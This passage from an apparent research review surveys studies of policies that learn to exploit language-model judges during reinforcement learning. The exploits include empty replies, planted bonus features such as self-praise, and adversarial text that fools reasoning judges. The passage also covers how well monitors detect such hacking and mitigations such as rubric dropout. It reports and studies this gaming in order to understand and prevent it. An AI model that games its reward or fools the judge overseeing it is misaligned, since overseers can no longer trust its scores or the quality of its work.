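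The false-positive rate alone still predicted well which patterns training would exploit. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often a randomly chosen exploited pattern would score higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, this happened 97.4% of the time when patterns were scored by exposure and 93.7% when they were scored by false-positive rate. The exposure formula's main advantage is in predicting which of several patterns the judge accepts will be exploited first.

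The 12 runs are not independent, because they began from only three starting policies. Six further runs are a better test, since each had its own starting policy and the researchers recorded their predictions before training. The researchers planted only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose them so that the pattern with higher exposure was either accepted less often or written less often. The policy exploited the predicted pattern first in all six runs. But the researchers trained only the starting policies for which exposure clearly favoured one pattern, so these runs don't test cases where the two patterns have similar exposure.

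Exposure also predicted roughly when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, doubling the exposure roughly halved the number of steps before it began. A curve fitted to those runs predicts step 62 for the lone symbol in the example, but exploitation began at step 40. In all six later runs, exploitation began earlier than the curve's central estimate, though within the predicted range.

Blocking a single pattern did not prevent exploitation in four repeated runs, in which a rule rejected that pattern whatever the judge's verdict. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, the policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later. When it blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, the policy exploited the same pattern as before. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit in three of the four runs,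 while the false-positive rate did so in none.

### Why exploitation came only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues classed problems as hard if the untrained policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. In seven of 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on easy problems did not spread even though their exposures were as high as 9.4, more than twice that of the lone symbol.

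The judges were no more lenient on hard problems, where they accepted 14.7% of the planted replies, the same as on easy ones. The difference lay in what each accepted reply was worth. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses in a group, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The 7/8 appears because this version of GRPO divides by 7 instead of 8 when it computes the variance. If an empty reply is the only accepted response in its group, its advantage is 2.47. If five correct answers are also accepted, its advantage falls to 0.54. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. The average advantage of an accepted reply was therefore 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

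Scaling by the standard deviation is only part of the reason. Without that scaling, as in Dr. GRPO, an accepted reply would still count about twice as much on hard problems, because its reward would be further above the group's mean.

For training to find it, a pattern also has to be accepted more often than the average response. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time. The policy gains by writing it on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of all responses. On easy problems, where the judge accepts about 64%, the policy does slightly better by solving the problem. Lyu and colleagues accounted for this with a second score, which replaces the false-positive rate with the pattern's expected advantage. This score picked the same first winners and raised the 97.4% above to 99.3%, mainly by correctly giving low scores to patterns on easy problems.

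The hard and easy problems came from two sources in different proportions, so they may differ in more than difficulty. The gap in advantage remained when the researchers looked only at problems from one source, but they did not repeat the training on those problems alone.

Difficulty also encourages cheating in models that have finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents with tools, found more exploits on harder versions of its tasks, although the opportunities to cheat were the same. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found the same trend for most of the models and games it tested. The models weren't learning from a reward during these tests, so GRPO's advantages can't explain the results.

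### The more accurate judge was exploited more often

Lyu and colleagues also used two judges from the earlier runs of Huang and colleagues, an original model and a fine-tuned version of it. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, half of them right and half wrong, at 97.9% compared with 93.3% for the original. But on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The starting policies were the same, so the difference came from the judges. The fine-tuned judge accepted the lone symbol on 63% of problems and the opening phrase on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original.

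An accuracy test on ordinary answers can't reveal this weakness, because ordinary answers almost never look like the planted replies. A judge can also be accurate and still resist these replies. xVerify, a small judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, had an accuracy of 98.5% and accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues also trained against a larger version of xVerify, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's marks throughout. They suggest that deceptive replies have more opportunity to steer a judge that writes out its reasoning.

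Newer judges are not always safer. Lyu and colleagues tested two Qwen models released in 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted even the most successful pattern on only 1.5% of problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the lone symbol on 84.7% of problems, though it rejected nearly everything else.

### How likely this is without planting

Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses followed any of the 14 patterns. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, total exposure would have been below 0.03, whereas the lowest exposure of any pattern exploited in the main runs was 1.92. The three control runs showed no exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge.

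The study therefore shows which pattern a policy exploits first once it regularly writes several of them, but not how often policies reach that point. Its evidence comes from one small policy on one kind of problem. A larger policy may find patterns outside the 14, and an audit can only measure patterns someone has thought of.

The 7-billion-parameter policies of Zhao and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues both learned to exploit the judge with empty replies that nobody had planted. The collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues involved about 120,000 responses, not many more than the 76,800 in each run of Lyu and colleagues, so training length alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The opening phrases may be easier to find than the other patterns, since many full solutions begin with one and the policy only has to stop early. Neither group reported how often its starting policy wrote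 such replies, so we can't calculate the exposure.

### What the formula suggests for a self-judge

None of these runs used a self-judge, so applying the formula to one is an inference. With a self-judge, the same weights determine how often the policy writes a pattern and how often the judge accepts it, at least at the start, whereas a separate judge creates no such link. If a model tends to accept the kinds of answer it tends to write, its own flaws will have the highest exposure. Wataoka and colleagues found a preference for familiar text in several judges, which is consistent with this. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), a paper on training a model on its own verdicts, warns that a self-judge may be most overconfident about the answers its policy produces most easily.

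If the policy and the judge share live weights, the rate at which the policy writes a pattern and the rate at which the judge accepts it can also rise together during training. Suppose the policy writes the pattern in 1% of its responses and the judge accepts it 30% of the time. With 256 responses per step, the expected number of rewards for the pattern is 0.77. If an update doubles the first rate and the judge is frozen, that number rises to 1.5. If the update also doubles the acceptance rate, it rises to 3.1. *Soft-SVeRL* describes an extreme case, in which a self-judge with shared weights accepts almost every response. In the paper's simplest version of this training, the policy's IFEval score fell by about 19 points in 400 steps, to well below its starting level.

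A judge's acceptance of a flawed answer is weaker evidence that training will exploit the flaw when the answer is near-empty. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a close relative of the policy that Lyu and colleagues trained, accepted one kind of unsupported claim on 90% of problems, but the untrained policy hardly ever wrote any of the 14 patterns. A self-judge that accepts such replies might therefore never encounter them in training, whereas the policy writes plausible wrong answers from the first step.

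## Separate judges under training: planted biases, weaker and stronger judges

A separate judge's weak points may not match the answers the policy produces most easily. But the judge still has preferences unrelated to quality, and a policy can learn to exploit them. With an ordinary judge, it is hard to tell which preference the policy has exploited, because the judge has many and its scores are the only measure of quality. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a single known preference. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a fixed bonus for one feature, and they record the two parts separately.

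### A planted bonus

In these runs, Qwen3-4B was trained with GRPO, and Qwen3.5-27B supplied both parts of the reward. It first graded each answer against the rubric, giving a clean score between 0 and 1. In a separate call, it checked only whether the answer had the planted feature. Every answer that did received a bonus of 0.5 points, half the range of the clean score.

The four features were certain words (forms of "empower" on one set of tasks, a "feel free" closing on the other), a warm tone, a rigid three-part format, and praise of the answer within the answer. The researchers tested each on HealthBench's medical questions and VerInstruct's instruction-following tasks. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to add the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell. The policy did not exploit the tone bonus on VerInstruct or the format bonus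 on HealthBench. The researchers suggest this was probably because it rarely used those features there.

They dated the start of hacking to the step when the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature were both above their thresholds. They tried twelve pairs of thresholds and took the step that came up most often. The table gives these steps, the odds ratio explained below, and the policy's score on a related benchmark after training. For the instruction tasks, the benchmark is IFBench, where a program can check whether an answer follows the instructions.

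| Tasks | Planted feature | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score | Score after training without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 | 47.4 |
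| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 | 33.3 |

Before training, the policy scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Self-praise did the most harm and left the policy well below its starting score on both benchmarks. On HealthBench, the tone and word bonuses prevented most of the improvement the policy would have made, but it still ended slightly above its starting score.

A general benchmark would not have revealed much of this. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers in pairs, the policy trained on VerInstruct to praise itself scored 10.5, against 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge favors some of the same patterns. Their clean score also comes from a judge. Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by 0.095 on average, which is close but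 does not rule out biases other than the planted ones.

### Why some bonuses take longer to find

The odds ratio compares the odds of finding a feature in good answers with the odds of finding it in the others. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5, and used only the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. If 10% of good answers contain self-praise, a ratio of 0.53 means that about 17% of the others do.

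Because GRPO reinforces whole answers, a feature that often appears in good answers becomes more common even without a bonus, and a bonus speeds this up. Self-praise appeared mostly in weaker answers, so their lower clean scores offset some of the bonus. For example, if self-praising answers score 0.2 points lower on the rubric, a bonus of 0.5 gives them a net advantage of only 0.3.

Within each set of tasks, the order of the odds ratios matches the order of discovery. Each set has three features, so random orderings would match in both sets one time in 36. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the policy writes a feature, which matters just as much under the exposure formula of Lyu and colleagues.

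The follow-up runs weaken the explanation further. Wang and colleagues repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and report that the relationship held at every size. But with both bonuses, the format feature on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the word feature on HealthBench, and the policy still took much longer to exploit it (316 steps against 133 at 0.3, and 262 against 70 at 1.0). The explanation may hold only among features on the same tasks.

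Format was also slow because it was harder for the policy to produce. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature directly, it produced the words in 100% of trials, the tone in 99% and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. In training, the share of answers with the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. The share with the planted words on HealthBench rose from 20% to 60% in 18 to 29 steps. A larger bonus made the policy find a feature sooner, but it did not help the policy learn to produce a difficult one any faster.

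Because the researchers knew when hacking began, they could also test whether it could be detected from the training logs alone. A language-model agent that could compare answers from different steps and run its own statistics estimated the starting point with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor, which read three answers at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately, reported nothing in three of the six runs. Real biases may be harder to spot than a planted phrase.

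### Scoring the policy with a stronger judge

Judges in real use have no planted bonus to subtract, so researchers usually have a stronger judge score the same answers. This design dates to 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that as a policy trains against a learned reward model, its quality rises, peaks and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. They also found that this quality curve changes smoothly with the size of the reward model.

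In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the stronger judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then trained three policies against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 GRPO steps. One policy, Llama-3.1-8B, came from a different developer than the judges.

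Nearly all policies trained against judges that gave a score directly eventually received close to the maximum of 9 from them. The stronger judge's scores for the same policies rose at first and then collapsed. A larger training judge generally raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent it. Giving that judge a rubric for each question, written by the stronger judge, raised their agreement from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the policy still learned to exploit the weaker judge.

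Policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also approached the maximum score, and this time the stronger judge's scores kept rising too. The researchers read the answers and found that the policies had earned these scores with adversarial text aimed at the judge, which the stronger judge scored as highly as the weaker one did. A rise in a stronger judge's scores is therefore weaker evidence that the answers are good than a fall is that the policy is hacking.

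The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the stronger judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge only to match the stronger judge's scores, its agreement with the stronger judge was almost the same (85.1 against 85.9), but the stronger judge's scores for the policy collapsed as before. Perhaps a judge that copies another model's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so that text written to fool the copy also fools the original. Agreement on a fixed set of answers did not predict which judge a policy would exploit in a way the stronger judge could detect.

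### The judge's accuracy against its lead over the policy

In these runs a larger judge was more capable both in absolute terms and relative to the policy. If a judge resists exploitation because of its capability relative to the policy, developers will need a better judge each time the policy improves, but if its own accuracy is enough, a good judge should stay useful.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% and 61% of held-out GSM8K problems before training. The eight judges were frozen Qwen, Llama and OLMo models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They graded solutions without reference answers, and the reward was the judge's calibrated probability that the solution was right. Wang trained 12 pairings of policy and judge with GRPO, using two to four seeds for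 each.

The measure of a judge's accuracy was its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Wang defined its lead over the policy as

$$\text{lead}=\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}}-\ln\frac{a}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the policy's accuracy before training. To measure how thoroughly the policy fooled the judge, Wang used

$$h=\frac{\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_0}{1-\text{FPR}_0},$$

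where $\text{FPR}_0$ is the judge's false-positive rate at the start. If a judge accepts 27% of wrong answers at the start and 86% later, $h$ is about 0.81. It reaches 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer.

Before the decisive runs, Wang chose two comparisons in which the lead and the accuracy lead to different predictions:

| Policy and judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Step at which $h$ reaches 0.5 | Average $h$, steps 101–150 |
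|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 2.40 | 0.844 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 7B judge | 1.49 | 0.873 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen 1.5B judge | 1.76 | 0.740 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen 3B judge | 0.99 | 0.808 | 37 | 0.65 |

The lead did not protect the judge. The policy exploited the 3B judge 3.5 times sooner than the 7B judge and about twice as thoroughly, even though the 3B judge had the larger lead (2.40 versus 1.49). In the other comparison, the more accurate judge also resisted exploitation better despite its smaller lead.

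Four judges also scored both policies, and each had a larger lead over the smaller one, but the larger lead gave little protection. The average $h$ in steps 101–150 was 0.37 for the small policy and 0.41 for the large one under the 7B Qwen judge, 0.82 and 0.65 under the 3B Qwen judge, and nearly equal for the two policies under the other two judges.

Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between the AUC and the average $h$ was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The lead's correlation with the average $h$ was −0.30, and the interval included zero. Neither measure's correlation with the step at which hacking began was clearly different from zero. The evidence that accuracy predicts how thoroughly a policy fools the judge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it predicts how soon this happens. Twelve pairings are too few to show formally that accuracy predicts better than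 the lead, as Wang acknowledges.

The outcome depended on the judge's model family as well as its size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all paired with the small policy, the average $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo. Within each family, the larger judge always did better. All these judges were ordinary chat models that answered yes or no without reasoning. The result may not apply to fine-tuned judges, since Lyu and colleagues found that policies exploited their fine-tuned judge more often than the original, even though the fine-tuned judge was more accurate.

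Training on the judges' verdicts never measurably helped, so the experiment can't show when such training stops helping. No pairing raised average accuracy on the 200 held-out problems by more than 4 points at any stage. By step 150, the smaller policy's accuracy had fallen from 33% to 9% under the 1.5B Qwen judge and to 2% under the 1B OLMo judge, but it was still 33% under the 7B Qwen judge. With the true answers as the reward, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts were the reason it hadn't improved. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, and might not have learned much from any reward in so few steps.

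Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, by as much as 24 points, but this is weak evidence of learning. During training, the policy picked its words at random according to their probabilities, while on held-out problems it always picked the most probable word. Wang measured accuracy both ways on the same held-out problems after 50 steps. For one policy, it had risen by 23 points with random picks but by only 3.5 points with the most probable words, a gain that could be due to chance. That policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already preferred.

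Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved about as many problems as the 1.5B policy it judged. The policy fooled it almost completely, as it had the 1.5B Qwen judge, so the result shows little about whether smaller judges are easier to fool. Nobody has yet run the same comparison with a judge clearly weaker than the policy.

### Larger judges and larger policies in story writing

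In creative writing, training does help for a while, at least according to a stronger judge, so we can look for a turning point. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 policies to write stories. Their stronger judge was Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which had received more votes. It was right for 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts as labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

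The researchers trained the policies with DPO, using fresh pairs at every step. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the smaller judge compared them in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. Every ten steps, for about 460 steps, the stronger judge compared the policy's current stories with others, and the researchers converted the results to Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

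The table shows the six best runs by the average of each run's five highest ratings. The "direct" judges gave only a verdict, while the "reasoning" judges wrote out their reasoning first.

| Judge | Policy | Average of five best ratings | Step of the highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 8B | 1645 | 450 |
| 14B, direct | 4B | 1630 | 430 |
| 8B, direct | 4B | 1513 | 460 |
| 8B, reasoning | 4B | 1488 | 460 |
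| 4B, direct | 4B | 1467 | 420 |
| 14B, reasoning | 4B | 1437 | 440 |

Among the direct judges, larger ones produced better-rated 4B policies, and increasing the judge's size still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. But a policy twice the size of its judge had the highest average rating. In a formula fitted to 16 runs, doubling the size of a direct judge added 136 points and doubling the size of the policy added 176. This shows that a policy can benefit from a judge smaller than itself, but it doesn't prove that the judge's size advantage is irrelevant, because a large policy may write better stories from the start.

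The lead seems to matter more for timing, though only with the reasoning judges. Against a 4B reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4B policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8B policy peaked at about step 130. The 8B policy had the highest peak of the four but stopped improving first. Under direct judges, most of the best runs peaked in the last 50 steps, so they were too short to show when a decline would begin. The study doesn't report repeated runs with different seeds, and the stronger judge's preferences could shift as the stories change.

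A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs was again a poor predictor of how good a policy it would train. The reasoning judges predicted the stronger judge's verdicts better than the direct judges did at every size, but the direct judges trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Similarly, a version of a 4B reasoning judge saved during its own training, when it was right on 79.2% of pairs, trained a better policy than a later version that was right on 82.3%.

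Liu and colleagues found the opposite, with reasoning judges leading to higher scores. In both studies, the judges that did better worked in the same way as the stronger judge, which reasoned in Liu and colleagues' study and answered directly in Raychev and colleagues'. Part of each result may therefore be due to the choice of stronger judge. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best points of matched runs, it chose the policy trained by the direct judge in only 42. In one run with a direct judge, 94% of the highest-rated stories began with the same line.

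### Leaving out part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with judges from other developers. They trained Qwen3 policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini marking each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked the policy's answers to separate benchmarks that had their own rubrics. When the 8B policy trained on medicine, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. On science, the score from Claude fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

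They blame the fixed rubric. Criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts, so a policy that learns one easy way to satisfy them, such as a standard set of headings, earns the reward on almost every prompt. To counter this, they leave out a random part of the rubric's criteria, usually 30% or 50%, at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO could not otherwise compare them. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

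Why this should help is less obvious than it looks. Let $u$ be an answer's lead over its group under the full rubric, before GRPO scales it, and suppose each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$. The lead that remains has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the answer's mark on it minus the group's average mark. Suppose one answer leads by four points because of a single criterion with weight 4, and another leads by four points because of four criteria with weight 1, with $\delta_k=1$ in each case. At $f=0.5$ both keep a lead of two points on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the answer that depends on one criterion and 1 for the other. The signal in favour of a shortcut becomes noisier.

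The shortcut still has the same average reward, and noise tends to cancel over many prompts. By this argument, dropout should slow the exploitation of a shortcut but not prevent it. Yang and colleagues offer the formula only as intuition.

The results are consistent with a slowdown. The table shows Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600, in percent, with the ordinary run's best score at any step for comparison.

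| Questions | Policy | Full rubric, best score | Full rubric | 30% left out | 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine | 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine | 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the later scores in 11 of 12 cases and left one unchanged, while the reward on the training questions stayed about the same. Dropout hardly changed the best score a run reached, and the 8B policy on science still lost 16 to 18 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. At step 600, criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met but Claude rejected made up 35% of the whole rubric in the 50% dropout run and 43% in the ordinary run. When the researchers extended the 8B runs from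 about 1.3 passes through the training data to two, the 50% run stayed ahead, so dropout did more than briefly delay the decline.

The gains were largest on criteria about substance, such as comparisons and limitations in the science answers. The 8B policy did slightly worse when trained with 60% of the medical criteria left out than with the full rubric. It also did slightly worse with a rival method that gives extra weight to the criteria on which the answers in a group differ most, perhaps because those include the ones the policy is learning to game.

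Rubrics often state the same requirement in several ways, so a shortcut can still work when one criterion is dropped. If three criteria state the same requirement and each is independently dropped half the time, all three are missing in only one step in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped whole groups, which raised Claude's scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

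Almost every figure comes from a single run, however, and the two runs of the only repeated setting differed by about 3 points. In that setting, the researchers trained the 4B policy on medicine with half of the criteria dropped individually. Claude's average was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 for the full rubric. The two runs that dropped whole groups of criteria scored 25.1 and 25.9. Most of the improvements on medicine are smaller than the difference between the repeated runs, so the science results, with gains of up to 7 points, are better evidence.

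In all six settings, an ordinary run stopped at its best point would have scored higher than any dropout run averaged over the later steps. Finding that point requires a stronger judge during training, and Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues used Claude only for the checks every 20 steps, which is much cheaper than having it mark every training answer.

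## Training runs in which the model's own judgement helped

A stronger judge can show when to stop training, but it costs more than using the policy's own verdicts, and on some tasks a self-judge has been enough to improve the policy. Simonds and colleagues raised a model's score on integrals using rewards from a frozen copy of the model, and Yuan and colleagues doubled Llama 2's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo through self-training. The strength of this evidence depends on whether anything outside the model checked the answers, whether the judge changed along with the policy, and whether a language model also scored the final result. The integrals had known solutions, but the win rate was based on judgements by GPT-4, which may have favoured longer answers.

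### A small judge with a detailed rubric

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*Grad2Reward*, 2026) trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each model's judge was a frozen copy of that model from before training. The judge checked each answer against one rubric criterion at a time, replying true or false, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

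The method also divides this reward among the tokens of the answer, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token the same advantage. For a verdict $z$ on answer $o$ to prompt $x$ under criterion $c$, the researchers calculate

$$b_t=\left(\nabla_{e_t}\log p(z\mid x,o,c)\right)^{\top}e_t,\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(b_k/\tau)}.$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the judge. The score $b_t$ estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict. The shares $\alpha_t$, computed from these scores, add up to 1, and $\tau$ sets how unequal they are. Each token receives its share of the reward, and its advantage depends on the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the answer.

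Suppose a four-token answer earns a reward of 1 and the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Adding each token's share to those after it gives 1.0, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, so the tokens leading up to the decisive third one get most of the credit. The last tokens get almost none, however good the answer. Since the method compares each token with the average over all tokens in the group, it tends to make the endings of answers less likely. This could encourage longer answers, and the final scores do not correct for length.

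Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with four different judges to test whether a larger judge would have helped. Another model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, then graded the trained model's answers to 500 held-out questions from each dataset.

| Judge in training | HealthBench | ResearchQA | RaR-Medicine | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 32.2 | 41.2 | 27.7 | 36.2 |
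| Qwen2.5-1.5B (self-judge) | 44.5 | 55.0 | 35.5 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.3 | 55.6 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 | 56.8 | 34.5 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 45.9 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 43.5 |

Averaged over the four datasets, the self-judge produced about 94% of the gain that the 30-billion-parameter judge did. The larger judge may have had an unfair advantage, since it seems to be the same model that scored the final answers. Plain GRPO, which gives one reward per answer, achieved about 72% of the self-judged policy's total gain, so dividing the reward among tokens was not the main reason for the improvement.

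Zhang and colleagues credit the policy's own potential rather than outside knowledge, but the rubrics, which came with the datasets and were specific to each question, contain a good deal of it. In an example from the judge's prompt, one criterion requires the answer to state that iron supplements can have unpleasant gastrointestinal side effects. A judge with that criterion only has to find the statement in the answer and doesn't need to know whether it is true. This probably explains why the size of the judge mattered so little. Zhou's judges, which accepted most wrong answers in school mathematics, had no such rubrics.

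Language models also scored the answers used to measure the final gains. When Mistral-Small-3.2, a judge from another developer, scored the same answers, the gain over the untrained policy was smaller for every policy on every dataset. For the 1.5B policy on HealthBench, it was 8.3 points instead of 12.3. The gains therefore remain under a different judge, but their size depends on which judge is used.

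Only one test of a self-judged policy had an answer key: GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. The policy scored 26.1%, compared with 24.7% for plain GRPO. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test provides no evidence about accuracy. The paper's mathematics results are better, but a separately trained model supplied the reward in those runs.

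A rubric can miss a contradiction within an answer. In one printed example, a traveller asks which malaria drug to take, and the trained policy replies that chloroquine does not work against *Plasmodium falciparum*, which it names as one of the two main malaria parasites. Later in the same answer, it describes chloroquine as effective against most strains of malaria. Zhang and colleagues praise the answer for its "high factual fidelity".

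### Ranking attempts that fail the same tests

Tests provide an outside check on programming tasks, but a crude one. If a policy makes eight attempts to fix a bug and all eight fail the tests, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing, even if one attempt nearly succeeded. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used tests to determine whether an attempt passed, and used the policy's judgement only to rank attempts with the same result. In the main runs, the policy ranked only failed attempts.

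The policies were Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, working as agents that searched a code repository, edited files and ran commands. After each batch of attempts, the current policy judged pairs of failed attempts at the same task. It picked the attempt that had made more useful progress and rated its preference as slight, clear or strong. The judge saw the actions and their results but not the policy's private reasoning, and it was instructed to ignore verbosity and confidence. It also saw a correct fix, which the policy never saw during its attempts.

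The researchers turned these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which attempt $i$ beats attempt $j$ with probability

$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

They fitted the scores $s_i$ to the choices, giving strong preferences more weight, and set aside differences close to zero. They turned the remaining scores into rewards between −0.15 and +0.15. An attempt that passed the tests earned 1, so a failed attempt could never earn more than a successful one, however badly the judge erred.

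The training algorithm helped keep the judge's influence small. Wu and colleagues used a method similar to GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, and the judge gives one +0.15, one −0.15 and the rest 0. The attempt the judge scored highest then has an advantage of 0.17, compared with 1 for a single success among eight. Under standard GRPO, the advantages would be 2.0 and 2.6, so the judge's opinion of a failure would count about three-quarters as much as a real success.

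The table compares training on tests alone with training on tests plus the self-judge. It gives the percentage of attempts that solved the task on two sets of real software issues and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Programs scored all the attempts.

| Policy and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 | 7.1 → 7.9 |
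| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 | 6.7 → 8.2 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 | 4.9 → 5.6 |

All nine comparisons favour the self-judge, but the gains are small. On Terminal-Bench, they amount to two to four more successes in 267 attempts. The reported standard deviations come from repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the model were retrained. The nine comparisons come from at most three pairs of training runs.

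When Wu and colleagues gave failed attempts random rewards in the same range, the 14B policy solved 30.9% of SWE-bench Verified, almost the same as with tests alone (31.0%). The judge's choices therefore seem to have carried real information, and chance is a less likely explanation. Ranking only the successful attempts raised the figure to 32.0%, and ranking both kinds gave 33.1%, no better than ranking failures alone. Successful attempts already earn the full reward, so the policy has less to learn from ranking them.

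The comparisons added about 20% to the training time. The 14B policy solved 33.2% after 270 steps with the self-judge, compared with 32.1% after 400 steps of training on tests alone.

The format of the verdict may also have mattered. In preliminary experiments, Wu and colleagues had the judge rank a whole group of attempts at once, or mark each attempt against a rubric, and saw no clear improvement. Pombal and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in pairwise choices, but here the policy had written both attempts in each pair.

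### Direct verdicts and narrower questions

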